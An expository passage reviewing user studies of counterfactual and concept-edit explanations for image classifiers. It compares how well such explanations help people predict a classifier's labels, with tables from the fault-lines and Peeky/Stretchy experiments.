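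The 2024 experiment also had no group that learned from labelled photographs alone, so some of the 93.9% may reflect what the students could see for themselves in the photographs. The group that saw only graphs avoids this problem, but without a comparison group, its results don't show whether reading edits works better than looking at a few labelled photographs of birds.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the students understood the classifier. The classifier only sorted the photographs into classes, and the students would have received much the same lesson if an ornithologist had sorted them. The test also counted an answer as correct if it matched the bird's class. A better test would include birds that the classifier mislabels and ask the students what label it gives.

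The researchers say they didn't repeat the experiment with rooms because people already know how kitchens differ from bedrooms. They imagine a set of photographs in which the bedrooms have televisions and the kitchens don't. A classifier trained on these photographs would rely on the televisions, and the edits from kitchen to bedroom would show this by often adding one. But people would ignore the television and use common sense to classify new rooms, so the researchers conclude that the explanation would be "of no value to humans".

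The explanation would be very valuable to someone who needs to predict the classifier. A person who understood it would expect the classifier to label a kitchen with a television "bedroom". A teaching experiment would mark that answer wrong, even though the classifier could give exactly that label.

### Recognising a change and predicting its effect

Methods that rely on people to name the edits need evidence that people can. In the StylEx study, volunteers watched short animations of faces, animals and leaves in which one attribute changed, and tried to pick out another animation of the same attribute. They were right 98% of the time for the age classifier, 96% for gender, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. In another part of the study, people described each change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the attribute with the greatest effect on perceived age.

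These results support the claim that people can recognise the edits, but the volunteers never had to predict how the classifier would respond. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) criticise similar tasks as too simple to measure what people have learned about a model. They are also wary of asking people whether they trust a model. In their pilot studies, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

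A test of explanations called "fault-lines" measured trust by whether people could anticipate the classifier. A fault-line is a minimal set of concepts to add or remove so that the label changes, so it is a kind of concept edit. The researchers found the concepts by grouping similar image regions, and they made the edits in the classifier's internal representation. Participants studied 25 images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, one type of explanation. They then had to predict its answers on eight new images without any help:

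| Explanation during training | People without a background in computer vision | People who had trained image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Saliency map (Grad-CAM) | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Region exchange by Goyal and colleagues | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines selected by a program trained on users' responses | 72.1% | 74.5% |

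Random guessing would give 6.6%. The group without explanations had seen the classifier's answers on the same 25 images, so the large gap suggests that the edits helped people learn something the answers alone didn't show. But each group had only 12 non-specialists or five specialists. The researchers also removed unclear concepts and fault-lines by hand because they couldn't find a way to automate this, so unfiltered explanations might have been less helpful.

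*Beyond Attribution* (2024) tests counterfactuals more directly. Participants saw a photograph, the label a classifier (YOLOv8) had given it, and an explanation. Some received a counterfactual stated in concepts, and others an attribution, which scores how much each concept contributed to the original label. Participants then predicted whether the classifier would give each new photograph a different label.

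Counterfactuals beat attributions by 6.8% on coverage and 14.2% on precision. In tests of this kind, coverage usually means how often people feel able to make a prediction, and precision means how often their predictions are right. In a related task, sufficient conditions, which list concepts that are enough to keep the label the same, beat attributions by 3.0% on coverage and 8.1% on precision. The counterfactual result is direct evidence that a concept edit can help people predict a classifier better than a list of important concepts does. The OCTET user study, on anticipating a driving model's failures, is consistent with this.

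### Explanations against plain examples

People can also study a classifier without an explanation by looking at pictures and the labels it gives them. Sixt and colleagues point out that Twitter users discovered in this way that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. An explanation is worth producing only if people learn more from it than from such examples.

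To test this, the researchers invented two animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. The position of one pair of legs largely determines which animal it is. A few animals have legs in an ambiguous position, and among these the Stretchies are more often red and the Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the type of animal, but only when the legs already make the type clear. Background colour and posture are unrelated to type.

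The animals are computer-generated, so the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see what their trained network relied on. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its labels, changing the animal's colour 7.1%, and changing the shape of the blocks 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. The researchers therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant to the network, and background and posture as irrelevant.

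They randomly assigned 240 people to three groups:

- One group saw 50 pictures sorted into five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- Another saw counterfactuals, with each row showing one animal as it gradually changed from one label to the other.
- The third saw "concepts" that a program had found inside the network. Each consisted of five example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted, but had no name.

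Participants then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant. The researchers had fixed their hypotheses and main statistical tests in advance. After they excluded people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, 192 remained. The table shows how often each group was right, where guessing would give 50%:

| Explanation | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
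|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% |
| Sorted pictures | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| Highlighted concepts | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures. They did help people find the colour bias, a hidden cue of the kind that someone checking a classifier would want to know about. The bias was hard to see in the sorted pictures because red and blue animals appeared in every column.

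The counterfactuals also misled some people about the background. As the animal changed, the background changed too, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who said they noticed this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. An edit meant to change only a named object would avoid this mistake, provided the image editor leaves everything else unchanged.

The poor result for highlighted concepts is weaker evidence against concept edits than it seems. Participants often saw the whole animal highlighted and couldn't tell whether this referred to its colour, shape or rotation. An edit such as "replace the red animal with a blue one" specifies that the colour changes. The result is evidence against explaining a classifier with unnamed regions, and supports the Athens group's preference for words.

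Explaining a classifier in words doesn't guarantee that people can predict what it will do. The weighted lists of named concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested were barely better than example pictures. Those lists showed how much each concept counted towards a label but not what to change in a picture, so an edit might still have worked better.

How people reason about evidence may be a greater obstacle for global explanations. Sixt and colleagues found that many participants expected every picture to fit a rule. They saw a few blue Stretchies and decided that colour couldn't matter, and most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others reasoned that Peekies were more *likely* to be blue, which helped them deal with the exceptions. A ranking of edits also describes tendencies, so a reader who takes "add a refrigerator" as a rule will dismiss it after seeing one kitchen without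 a refrigerator, or trust it too much.

None of these studies gave people a ranking of edits totalled over many images. The Athens group's teaching experiment came closest, because its students had to notice for themselves which edits recurred across pairs of birds. With a ranking, they would not have to count the edits themselves, but whether it would help them predict a classifier's decisions is an open question.

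The artificial scenes of CLEVR-Hans3 would make a good test because the network's bias is already known. It associates the first class with large cubes that are grey. One group could read the ranking, with "grey large cube" near the top, and another could study the same number of scenes sorted by the class the network assigned them. Both groups would then see a scene with a large blue cube and a large cylinder and predict whether the network would put it in the first class.
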